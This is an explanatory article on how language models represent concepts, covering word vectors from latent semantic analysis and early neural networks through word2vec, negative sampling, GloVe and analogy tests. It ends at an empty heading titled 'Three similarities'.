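# How language models represent concepts: from word embeddings to probing classifiers and sparse dictionaries

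## Words as vectors before 2013

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Each word enters as a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the program computes further vectors from these until the last one yields the probabilities. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked in these vectors for human concepts, meaning properties a person can name and label, such as plural, female, past tense or true. Some have measured distances and directions between the vectors of different words. Others have trained a classifier, known as a probe, to predict a concept from a vector. A newer line of work splits each vector into a few parts, each along a direction from a large set, without deciding beforehand what any part represents.

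These methods find many concepts, but people disagree about how much this reveals about the model, because a concept that a researcher can read out of a vector may have no effect on what the model does.

### Vectors, layers and classifiers

A vector of two numbers is a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Suppose someone counts how often four words occur near "drink" and near "grow" in some texts, and gets coffee (8, 6), tea (4, 3), juice (5, 0) and wheat (0, 5). One way to compare two words is to multiply their numbers place by place and add the results, which gives the dot product. For coffee and tea, it is 8×4 + 6×3 = 50. The dot product grows with the length of the arrows, so a frequent word gets a large dot product with almost any word that shares its contexts. Dividing by the two lengths (10 for coffee, 5 for tea) removes that effect and gives the cosine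 similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Coffee and tea score 50/50 = 1, although coffee is twice as common. Coffee and wheat score 0.6, and juice and wheat score 0.

A linear classifier also uses a dot product. It multiplies each number in a word's vector by a weight, adds the results, and gives a positive result if the sum exceeds a threshold. With the weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 0, our four words get 2, 1, 5 and −5, so the classifier picks out the beverages. The weights also form an arrow, so we can picture the classifier as measuring how far each word lies along the arrow's direction. The arithmetic is the same in 300 dimensions, although we can't draw such a space.

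*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described neural networks whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the outputs of the units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total x through a curve such as 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives a value between 0 and 1. The outputs of a whole layer for one input form a vector, called the layer's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what their units should do, which training has to determine. Back-propagation compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

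Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. In a transformer, each word starts with a fixed vector, its embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. Each layer then adds information from the other words in the text, weighted by how well their vectors match, in a step called attention. It then runs the result through a small network of the kind described earlier. After a few layers, "bank" has different vectors in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". These context-dependent vectors are called activations, and the space in which embeddings or activations lie is called a latent space.

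### Decodable and used

A toy network is meant to output 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. Its input is two numbers, p (1 for plural) and t (1 for past tense). Its two hidden units compute h₁ = p + t and h₂ = p − t, and its output unit computes (h₁ + h₂)/2. This equals p, so the output is always correct.

A linear classifier trained on the hidden layer to predict the tense will learn (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals t, so it will always be right. Tense is therefore "decodable" from the activation, meaning that a classifier can predict it. But tense is not "used", because it does not affect the model's output. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ raises the classifier's reading of the tense by 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Looking for hidden units that don't affect the output would not have revealed this, because both units do.

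Training may not remove such a leftover, because back-propagation changes weights only to reduce error, and a number that doesn't affect the output causes no error. A classifier can therefore accurately read information from a vector even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. To establish that the network uses the information, someone has to change the activation while the model runs and watch the output, as we just did on paper. Researchers call this an intervention, and they began doing it on a large scale only decades after the first word vectors.

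### Counting contexts

The oldest way of getting vectors for words doesn't need a neural network. It is based on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris set out the idea in *Distributional Structure* (1954), and J. R. Firth popularised it a few years later with the line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". A computer can't measure similarity of meaning directly, but the hypothesis lets it estimate that similarity by counting the contexts in which words occur.

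The best-known early method of this kind came from library search. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) wanted to find documents by topic, while the search systems of the time matched words. According to figures the paper cites, two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 per cent of the time. Matching words can therefore miss relevant documents, and it can also return irrelevant ones that use a query word in a different sense. They treated the words in a document as a noisy sample of the words that could have been there. For example, if 95 of the 100 documents containing "access" also contain "retrieval", the other five are probably relevant to a search for "retrieval".

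Latent semantic analysis (LSA) applies this reasoning to all words and documents at once. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, ran it on an encyclopedia for young students.

1. Build a table with one row for each word and one column for each text. They had 60,768 words and 30,473 articles, or the opening of each article where it was long, 4.6 million words in all. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the text.
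2. Adjust the counts. Each count n becomes ln(1 + n), divided by the word's entropy, which measures how evenly the word is spread over the texts. A word that turns up everywhere gets little weight, since meeting it gives no clue to which text one is reading.
3. Factor the table. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any table X as a product of three, X = W S C′. W has a row for each word and C′ a column for each text. S holds a list of numbers, the singular values, which measure how much of the variation in the table each new dimension accounts for.
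4. Keep the dimensions with the largest singular values, around 300 of them, and delete the rest. Among all tables that 300 dimensions can produce, the result is the closest to the original in the least-squares sense. Every word now has a vector of 300 numbers, and so does every text.
5. Compare words by the cosine between their vectors.

The fourth step brings out relations between words that plain counting misses. Landauer and Dumais show this with nine titles of technical memoranda, five about computer interfaces and four about the mathematics of graphs. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, and their rows in the raw table correlate at −0.38. But both words occur with "interface", "system" and "computer". Two dimensions are too few to represent the difference between them, so when only two remain, the correlation rises to 0.94. For "human" and "minors" (a term from graph theory),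 it falls from −0.29 to −0.83. The reconstructed table also gives "trees" a value of 0.66 in the title "Graph minors: A survey", where the word does not appear.

Landauer and Dumais then gave the full model 80 retired synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question had one word and four alternatives, and the model chose the alternative with the largest cosine. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 per cent, including a quarter point for each of six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5 per cent. The model's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, the best scores were between 45 and 53 per cent, at around 300 dimensions, compared with 13 per cent at two or three dimensions and 16 per cent for the full table without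 any reduction.

The famous match with the applicants deserves less weight than it gets. With 80 questions, such a score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so agreement to a tenth of a point is luck. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005), in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, raised the same worry about the test and built a replacement with thousands of questions. Landauer and Dumais also chose the number of dimensions that scored best on the test itself, which they concede takes some advantage of chance. However, the gap between 300 dimensions and no reduction is far too large to come from either the margin of error or the choice of dimensions.

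Deerwester and colleagues were cautious about how much meaning they attributed to these vectors. In a footnote, they explain that by "semantic structure" they mean only the correlations in the way words appear in documents, and they did not try to interpret the individual dimensions. The method also ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same text, and it gives a word with two senses a single vector. Landauer and Dumais offered two readings of LSA's results. The conservative one is that much of the knowledge measured by a vocabulary test can be recovered from the statistics of word usage. The bolder one is that people learn words by some process with the same effect as LSA. The test results support the conservative reading reasonably well, and later work on word vectors did not depend on the bolder one.

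The question of whether a model uses the information in its vectors hardly arises for LSA, because the word vectors are the end product. The cosine adds up contributions from all 300 dimensions, and no later component could use one property of a word and ignore another. Landauer and Dumais pointed out, though, that LSA can also be described as a three-layer network with a unit for every word, a unit for every text and several hundred units in between. By then, other researchers had been training networks with hidden layers for a decade, on tasks that the networks needed those layers to perform.

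### Networks that learn their own features

Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) compares two ways a network can represent concepts. Each concept can have its own unit, or it can be a pattern of activity over many units, with similar concepts getting similar patterns so that whatever the network learns about one carries over to its neighbours. In earlier demonstrations of this carry-over, the experimenter had chosen the patterns and so had put the similarities in by hand, but Hinton wanted the network to find them.

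His test case was two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with identical structure. Each fact is a triple such as "Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer". Given the person and the relationship, the network has to turn on the output unit for the right relative, or for all of them if there are several. Every person has a separate input unit, so the input makes no two people more alike than any other two. But the 24 person units feed into a layer of only six, which is too few for one unit per person, so the network has to represent people by features they share.

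Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible triples, then examined the weights from the 24 people to the six units to see which features it had learned. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same pattern. The input did not label anyone by generation or branch. The network also got the four triples it had not been trained on right, though this is a very small sample.

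The training method provides evidence that the network used this information, beyond the fact that it could be decoded. After every change, the researchers shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent. A weight could keep its size only by continuing to reduce the error, so its final size indicates how useful it was. The tense signal in the toy network above would have faded away under this procedure. The evidence for use is indirect, since nobody altered the generation unit to see whether the answers changed, but it is better than much of the later evidence.

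Hinton also sketched how a network could use a concept. Suppose one unit is active for old people. A second unit could respond when the first person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, as "husband" is in his conventional families. It could then activate the feature "old" for the person to be named. Hinton called this a micro-inference. He was cautious about what the unit for old people means, and suggested avoiding the question of whether the network really understands "old" by listing the people for whom the unit is active. A good set of units divides people in ways that help to state the regularities of the family. Much of the later work on probes starts with such a list, in the form of labelled examples, and tests whether a classifier can recover the division.

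### Word classes from word order

People had already sorted the family-tree facts into triples. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) instead gave a network running text. The network received one word at a time and had to predict the next, a task that requires some memory. Elman provided it by copying the hidden layer after each word into a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden layer together with the following word. Networks with such loops are called recurrent.

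A program generated the text by filling in templates with 29 words, producing 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Each word was a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so the input did not indicate that "woman" and "plate" are nouns. The network could not predict the next word with certainty because the program chose words at random. But after six passes through the 27,354 words, its outputs were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 between the two.

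Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network again and saved the activations of the 150 hidden units at every word. He averaged these activations for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar vectors or groups until they form a single tree. The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs were grouped by whether they take an object always, sometimes or never. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with separate groups for humans and animals among the animate nouns, and for food and breakable things among the inanimate ones. Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout the text and ran it through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared in the position "man" had occupied.

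According to a footnote in the paper, Tony Plate had warned Elman that the averaging could produce such clusters even in a network that had learned nothing. The hidden layer carries traces of the preceding words, and words of one class follow the same kinds of words, so their averages would be similar. Elman then clustered all the single occurrences without averaging and found the same tree, with no occurrence of any word on another word's branch. This largely answers Plate, but the evidence against his explanation is in the upper part of the tree, because even an untrained network would tend to group occurrences of one word, which share an input. Plate's warning applies more strongly to the "zog" result, since "zog" replaces "man" in exactly the same contexts.

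The activations for single occurrences of "boy" differed from sentence to sentence, and those at the beginning of a sentence tended to group apart from those at the end. The activations for "girl" were arranged the same way. Elman concluded that these activations are not really representations of words, because they always include the context. Activations in a transformer also include the context.

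Elman did not claim that the network knew what its classes were about, since it had learned only from word order. He cites the psychologist Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The network's predictions respect word classes, so some information about those classes must pass through the hidden layer, which is the only route to the output. Clustering cannot show in what form the output layer reads this information. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar, which can be drawn as a map of nodes with permitted moves between them. With the minimum number of hidden units, the hidden patterns came to correspond to the nodes, but a network could recognise the grammar's strings perfectly without any such correspondence. The toy network showed that a concept can be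 visible in the activations but unused. This study showed that a network can also follow a grammar perfectly without the grammar's categories appearing in its activations in the form a linguist would expect.

### Word vectors as part of a language model

Elman's network used a vocabulary of only 29 words. With a real vocabulary, predicting the next word by counting runs short of data, because most sequences of even five or six words never occur in any collection of text, however large. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used word vectors to address this problem in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their model keeps a table with one vector for each word. To predict the next word, it looks up the vectors of the last few words, joins them end to end, passes them through a hidden layer and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities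 that add up to 1.

The table starts out random, and back-propagation adjusts it along with all the other weights. Words that lead to similar predictions therefore tend to get similar vectors. As an example of the benefit, Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a fairly high probability to "A dog was running in a room", because "cat" and "dog", "walking" and "running", and other such pairs have similar vectors. In their tests, the model predicted text better than the best counting methods of the day.

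This model also relies on the distributional hypothesis, but it uses prediction instead of counting. Unlike LSA's vectors, these are part of a larger model. The previous words can affect the prediction only through them, so the model certainly uses the vectors as a whole. That does not establish whether it uses any particular concept found in them, just as the output's reliance on both hidden units did not establish this for the toy network.

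The model was slow to train because it had to score every word in the vocabulary for each prediction. This made training on very large collections of text impractical on the computers of 2003. Ten years later, word2vec made word vectors quick to train, partly by leaving out the hidden layer.

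## How word2vec and GloVe learn word vectors, 2013–2015

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, is a program that learns word vectors from plain text. Bengio's 2003 network was a language model that learned word vectors in order to make good predictions. Word2vec makes predictions only to learn the vectors, so its designers could simplify the prediction task until it took little computation, which accounts for much of the program's speed. GloVe, which three researchers at Stanford published a year later, fits its vectors directly to a table of word counts. Although the two programs look quite different, researchers had shown by 2015 that both compress nearly the same table.

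### Predicting a word or its neighbours

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two designs for learning word vectors. In the sentence "She drinks black coffee every morning", a window of two words on either side of "coffee" contains "drinks", "black", "every" and "morning". The continuous bag-of-words design (CBOW) averages the vectors of these four words and predicts "coffee" from the average. Word order doesn't affect the average, hence "bag of words". Skip-gram instead uses "coffee" to predict each of the four neighbours separately, so this one position yields four training pairs, such as (coffee, drinks) and (coffee, morning).

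Mikolov and colleagues trained both designs on the same 320 million words and tested them on analogy questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" Skip-gram got 55 per cent of the questions about meaning right, against 24 per cent for CBOW. On questions about grammar, CBOW got 64 per cent right and skip-gram 59. Most of the later theory concerns skip-gram.

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors. It uses the word vector, w, when the word is in the middle of the window, and the context vector, c, when the word is a neighbour. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, calls them the input and output vectors. Words rarely occur next to themselves, but a model with only one vector per word could never give "coffee" a low score as a neighbour of "coffee", because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which can't be negative.

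The dot product w·c is the score of a pair. In the basic version of skip-gram, a softmax turns the scores of all possible neighbours into probabilities. As in Bengio's network, this is slow because the vocabulary may contain millions of words. Rong points out that learning the context vectors takes much more computation than learning the word vectors, because each step changes every context vector but only one word vector.

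### Negative sampling

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided this cost by changing the question. The model no longer has to pick the neighbour out of the whole vocabulary. It gets one pair at a time and has to tell whether the pair comes from the text or from a random draw. For each true pair (w, c), the program draws k random context words n₁, …, nₖ, known as negative samples, and training tries to increase

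log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·n₁) + … + log σ(−w·nₖ).

Here σ(x) is again the curve 1/(1 + e^−x), and σ(w·c) is the model's probability that the pair is a true one. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the other terms are the log probabilities that the random pairs are random. The sum is highest when true pairs have large positive dot products and random pairs have large negative ones. The original paper explains little of this, and Goldberg and Levy (2014) wrote *word2vec Explained* to explain the formula because they found the paper's description "somewhat cryptic".

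To see what one update does, suppose that k = 1 and that each vector has only two numbers. The word vector of "coffee" is (1, 1), the context vector of its true neighbour "drinks" is (1, −1), and the randomly drawn word is "treaty", with context vector (0, 1).

1. Compute the two dot products, which are 0 for "drinks" and 1 for "treaty".
2. Turn them into probabilities. The model gives the true pair a probability of 0.5 and the random pair 0.73. The right answers are 1 and 0, so the first is 0.5 too low and the second 0.73 too high.
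3. Move the context vectors. "Drinks" moves towards the vector of "coffee" by its error times a small step size, say 0.1, and ends up at (1.05, −0.95). "Treaty" moves away from "coffee" and ends up at (−0.07, 0.93).
4. Move the word vector of "coffee" towards the old vector of "drinks" and away from that of "treaty", in the same proportions. It ends up at (1.05, 0.88).

The probability of the true pair is now 0.57 and that of the random pair is 0.68. All other vectors are unchanged. If "tea" also occurs near "drinks", the same kind of update moves its vector in the same direction. This is how words with similar neighbours come to have similar vectors. Rong compares the process to strings that pull each vector back and forth between its neighbours' vectors until the positions settle.

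Some of the program's settings also turned out to matter a good deal. Mikolov and colleagues recommended a k of 5 to 20 for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to their counts raised to the power of 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. This worked better than the plain counts in every task they tried. They also deleted many occurrences of very common words before training. Almost every noun occurs near "the", so pairing the two teaches the model little. They deleted each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of a text, the program keeps only about 1.4 per cent of its occurrences, while words with a frequency below t lose none.

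### Why training became cheap

In their first paper, Mikolov and colleagues estimated how much computation a model needs by counting the numbers it has to access for each training example. A network like Bengio's might read ten previous words and have 100 numbers per word vector, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words. The ten word vectors contain 1,000 numbers, and connecting them to the hidden layer takes 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 weights. Connecting the hidden layer to every word in the vocabulary takes another 500 million.

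Hierarchical softmax had already reduced that last figure. It arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree, so reaching any of a million words takes about 20 left-or-right decisions and about 500 × 20 = 10,000 weights. Most of the remaining computation then involves the 500,000 weights into the hidden layer. CBOW has no such hidden layer. With the same ten words and the same tree, it accesses about 1,000 + 100 × 20 = 3,000 numbers, about 170 times fewer than the network. With negative sampling and k = 5, a skip-gram pair involves seven vectors, or 700 numbers.

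The two papers report these training times:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Words of text | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | about 8 weeks, one processor |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 1 day, one processor |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 3 days, one processor |
| Network of Bengio's type | 100 | 6 billion | 14 days, 180 processor cores |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 2 days, 140 cores |
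| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 2.5 days, 125 cores |
| Skip-gram, negative sampling (k = 5) | 300 | 1 billion | 38 minutes |
| The same, with common words thinned out | 300 | 1 billion | 14 minutes |

At the last of these rates, training covers about 100 billion words a day, which matches what Mikolov and colleagues claim for one machine. Negative sampling accounts for only part of this speed. Hierarchical softmax took 41 minutes on the same billion words, hardly longer than negative sampling, but its vectors got 47 per cent of the analogy questions right, against 59 per cent for negative sampling. The large time savings came from dropping the hidden layer, skipping many occurrences of common words and using fast code that ran on several processor cores at once.

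### What the dot products converge to

Negative sampling draws random words without checking whether they are true neighbours. It can draw "drinks" as a random neighbour for "coffee", and the update then pushes apart the same two vectors that the true pairs pull together. The dot product settles where the two forces balance. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg derived this balance point in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

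Let D be the total number of word–context pairs in the text, #(w) and #(c) the numbers of pairs that contain the word w and the context c, and #(w,c) the number of pairs that contain both. During one pass through the text, the true pair comes up #(w,c) times. The program also makes k random draws for each of the #(w) pairs that contain w, and a fraction #(c)/D of these draws will be c. The expected number of random pairs (w, c) is therefore k·#(w)·#(c)/D. If we write x for the dot product w·c, everything in the objective that depends on x is

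#(w,c)·log σ(x) + [k·#(w)·#(c)/D]·log σ(−x).

To find the best x, set the derivative to zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x), so at the best x

#(w,c)·σ(−x) = [k·#(w)·#(c)/D]·σ(x).

The ratio σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

x = log [#(w,c)·D / (#(w)·#(c))] − log k.

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often they occur together to how often they would by chance. So the best dot product is PMI minus log k. Linguists had used PMI to measure the association between words since around 1990.

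Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs, "coffee" occurs in 100 of them, the context "drinks" occurs in 200, and both occur in 20. By chance, we would expect both in 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 pairs. The actual count is ten times that, so their PMI is ln 10, or about 2.30. With k = 5, the dot product should be ln 10 − ln 5 = ln 2, or about 0.69.

We can check this by counting the classifier's training pairs. The true pair appears 20 times. The program also makes 5 × 100 = 500 random draws for "coffee", and 2 per cent of them, or 10, will be "drinks". The classifier receives the same input for all 30 pairs, so the best probability it can give each of being true is 20/30. This matches σ(ln 2) = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

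The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg tested it on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533. The full table of PMI values for this vocabulary has about 36 billion cells, while two vectors of 1,000 numbers for each word come to about 380 million numbers. The vectors therefore have to approximate the table, and they approximate frequent pairs more accurately because the objective penalises errors on those pairs more heavily. The objective ended up 6 to 7 per cent away from its theoretical best with 1,000 dimensions, and 39 per cent away with 100 dimensions and k = 5.

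The derivation also draws the random words in proportion to their counts, whereas word2vec first raises the counts to the power of 3/4. This changes how the formula measures a context's frequency, but not the form of the result. Pairs that never occur are harder to handle, because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which no dot product can reach. In practice a moderately negative dot product is enough, because σ(−5) is already below 0.01 and lowering it further gains almost nothing.

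### GloVe

Word2vec goes through the text updating its vectors one word pair at a time, even when the same pair recurs. Pennington, Socher and Manning thought this wasteful, so in *GloVe* (2014) they counted all the pairs first. They started from the idea that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities express meaning better than the probabilities themselves. In a collection of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it is 0.96. The ratio is far from 1 for words that distinguish ice from steam and close to 1 for words that don't.

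Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to reproduce these ratios. They required that the dot product of (ice − steam) with the context vector of "solid" be the logarithm of 8.9, or about 2.2. For "gas" it should be about −2.5, and for "water" and "fashion" it should be near zero. The requirement holds if each dot product equals the logarithm of the pair's count, apart from one constant for the word and another for the context. GloVe therefore looks for the vectors and constants that make this sum over all pairs as small as possible:

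Σ f(#(w,c)) · (w·c + b_w + b_c − log #(w,c))².

The constants b_w and b_c, called biases, can account for the overall frequency of the word and the context. The function f gives a pair that occurs n times a weight of (n/100)^(3/4), up to a maximum of 1. A pair that occurs once has a weight of 0.03, a pair that occurs ten times has 0.18, and any pair that occurs at least 100 times has 1. Without these weights, the many rare pairs, whose counts are mostly noise, would dominate the fit.

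In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan noted in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that if GloVe's biases were fixed at b_w = log #(w) and b_c = log #(c), it would fit almost the same table as word2vec. The target for each dot product would be log #(w,c) − log #(w) − log #(c), which is PMI − log D. For "coffee" and "drinks", this is ln 10 − ln 10,000, or about −6.9. Word2vec's target for the pair was 0.69, but the two targets differ by the same amount for every pair in the table. GloVe actually learns its biases, so they can take other values.

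A larger difference is that word2vec learns from word pairs that never occur together, while GloVe skips them because f(0) = 0. These pairs make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table. Word2vec's random draws can pair two common words that never occur together, and training then pushes their dot product down.

Counting the word pairs in six billion words took about 85 minutes on a single thread, and each pass over the resulting table took 14 minutes on 32 cores. Pennington and colleagues made 100 passes to train vectors of 300 numbers. On the analogy questions, GloVe scored 71.7 per cent, against 69.1 for skip-gram and 65.7 for CBOW trained on the same text. GloVe also stayed ahead when the programs had equal training time, but that comparison was not entirely fair, because the word2vec code could make only one pass through the text. Pennington and colleagues filled its extra time by increasing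 the number of random draws, and going beyond about ten made word2vec's results worse.

### Counting against predicting

Older methods, such as latent semantic analysis, also started from a table of counts, and people wanted to know whether training by prediction produced better vectors. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) ran the first broad comparison in *Don't count, predict!*. They built 36 sets of vectors by counting and 48 with word2vec's CBOW, all from the same 2.8 billion words, and tested them on 14 benchmarks, four of which were subsets of others. The three researchers had long experience with count vectors and admitted they had hoped to find that word2vec was hype.

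CBOW beat the count vectors on nearly every test. On WordSim353, a list of 353 word pairs that people have rated for relatedness, the best count vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ratings and the best CBOW vectors reached 0.75. The best count vectors answered 76 per cent of the 80 TOEFL synonym questions that Landauer and Dumais had used, and the best CBOW vectors answered 91 per cent. On the analogy questions, the scores were 49 per cent for count vectors and 68 per cent for CBOW. The two approaches performed about equally only in judging how well a noun fits a verb, for instance as its object. The gap remained when Baroni and colleagues chose the settings on one small test and applied them to the others. Poorly chosen settings also hurt the count vectors far more. Their worst correlation on WordSim353 was 0.16, compared with 0.60 for CBOW.

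These results are hard to square with Levy and Goldberg's derivation. If skip-gram approximates a table of PMI values, then vectors that people compute directly from such a table should do about as well. Levy and Goldberg tried this in two ways. They first used the rows of the table themselves as word vectors, after subtracting log k from every cell and replacing all negative values with zero. The zeros remove the infinite values, and they lose less than one might fear, since people also find it easier to name things that go with Canada (snow) than things that don't (desert). They then compressed the same table to 1,000 dimensions with SVD, the method behind latent semantic analysis. The best results of each method over three values of k were:

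| Test | Rows of the table | SVD of the table | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 (correlation) | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| MEN, another similarity test (correlation) | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Mixed analogies (share correct) | 0.655 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
| Grammatical analogies (share correct) | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.627 |

The three methods are about equal on similarity. SVD does worse than skip-gram on both sets of analogies, and the uncompressed table also falls far behind on the grammatical ones. Yet the uncompressed table comes within 0.0001 per cent of the best possible value of skip-gram's own objective. So reaching that optimum is not what makes vectors good at grammatical analogies, and some of skip-gram's success must come from the way it falls short of it. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the weighting explains the difference. Grammatical analogies depend on very common context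 words, such as "the", "many" and "had", and skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas SVD weights every cell equally. This fits the results, but they did not test it by running a weighted factorisation.

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan then looked to word2vec's settings for the cause of the remaining gap. The original papers mention some of these settings only in passing and others not at all, and nobody had given the count methods the same advantages. One of them, the power of 3/4, helps because PMI overrates rare contexts. In our text of 10,000 pairs, a context word that occurs only once, next to "coffee", gets a PMI of ln 100, twice that of "drinks", which occurs next to "coffee" 20 times. Raising the context counts to the power of 3/4 before computing PMI lowers such values by treating rare contexts as more common than they are. This change alone improved the vectors by an average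 of more than three points per task. Baroni and colleagues did not include it in their 36 sets because Levy and colleagues were the first to apply it to PMI.

Other settings affect what it means for two vectors to be similar. GloVe adds each word's context vector to its word vector at the end of training. Levy and colleagues show that the cosine between two such sums is higher when the words occur in similar contexts, as "coffee" and "tea" do, and also when they occur near each other, as "coffee" and "drinks" do.

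Once all the methods could use similar settings, Levy and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either counting or predicting. In many cases, changing a single setting helped more than switching to a better algorithm or a larger collection of text. Baroni and colleagues' result therefore fairly describes the programs as people used them in 2014, when word2vec came with good default settings and count methods did not, but it is weak evidence that prediction extracts something from text that counting misses. Pennington and colleagues had already argued that the two approaches are "not dramatically different at a fundamental level".

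### Concepts and co-occurrence

Skip-gram and GloVe treat text as a list of word–context pairs, and the order of the list does not affect the objective. Everything they learn about a word therefore comes from how often it occurs near each other word, and any concept that a researcher finds in the vectors must be recoverable from those counts. If a classifier can pick out plural nouns, for example, they must have different neighbours from singular nouns, perhaps more of "these" and "are". Two words with the same counts would have the same best vectors, even if their meanings were different.

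Compression loses information, so a concept that is present in the co-occurrence counts may be missing from the 300-dimensional vectors. But compression can also make a concept easier to read. The difference between ice and steam is spread over thousands of cells in the co-occurrence table, and GloVe is trained to summarise it in a single vector, ice − steam.

We can also tell more easily whether these models use a concept than we could with the toy network, where tense was decodable but had no effect on the output. Every update to a word vector adds or subtracts multiples of context vectors, so training can move a word only in directions that affected the predictions of its neighbours at the time. If training has put a concept into the word vectors, then the concept mattered to the predictions at some stage of training. But people rarely want those predictions, and usually discard the context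 vectors and pass the word vectors on to another program, which may not use the concept.

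## Word analogies and concept directions, 2013–2026

GloVe was designed so that the difference between two word vectors, such as ice − steam, would capture a difference in meaning. If this works in general, woman − man should be close to queen − king, since the words in each pair differ in the same way. In 2013, researchers found the match good enough to solve many word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. This made it plausible that a concept such as female has a concept direction, a direction in the latent space along which vectors differ depending on whether the concept is present. Later work showed that the usual analogy test makes these directions look more regular than they are.

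### The offset method and its test sets

Take the question "man is to woman as king is to what?" The offset method answers it in four steps.

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute king + (woman − man). The part in brackets is the offset.
3. Search the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, skipping the three words in the question.
4. Count the answer as right only if it is exactly the expected word, "queen". A synonym counts as a mistake.

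Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced the method in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took vectors from recurrent networks trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and wrote 8,000 grammar questions to test them, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" Accuracy was 34.7 per cent with vectors of 640 numbers and 39.6 per cent with vectors of 1,600 numbers that combined several networks. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis of the same text reached 16.5 per cent. Guessing among 82,000 words would get almost nothing right. The combined vectors were much more accurate on verbs (62 per cent) than on nouns (29) or adjectives (24).

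The larger test set that Mikolov and colleagues released with word2vec became the standard. It has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are about meaning (such as capitals, currencies and family terms) and 10,675 are about grammar. They listed word pairs by hand and then combined them, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. The set is therefore less varied than its size suggests. According to *SubGram* (2018), the 10,675 grammar questions come from 313 distinct pairs. The world's capitals account for 4,524 questions and gender pairs such as king and queen for 506, so an overall score depends far more on geography than on gender.

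The best skip-gram vectors in that paper answered 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Mikolov and colleagues also tried looser relations outside the test set, with mixed results. When given Japan and sushi as the example pair, the method returned bratwurst for Germany, but tapas for France and pizza for the United States. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. We would expect this if each offset is a shared direction plus its own noise, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

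### Three similarities

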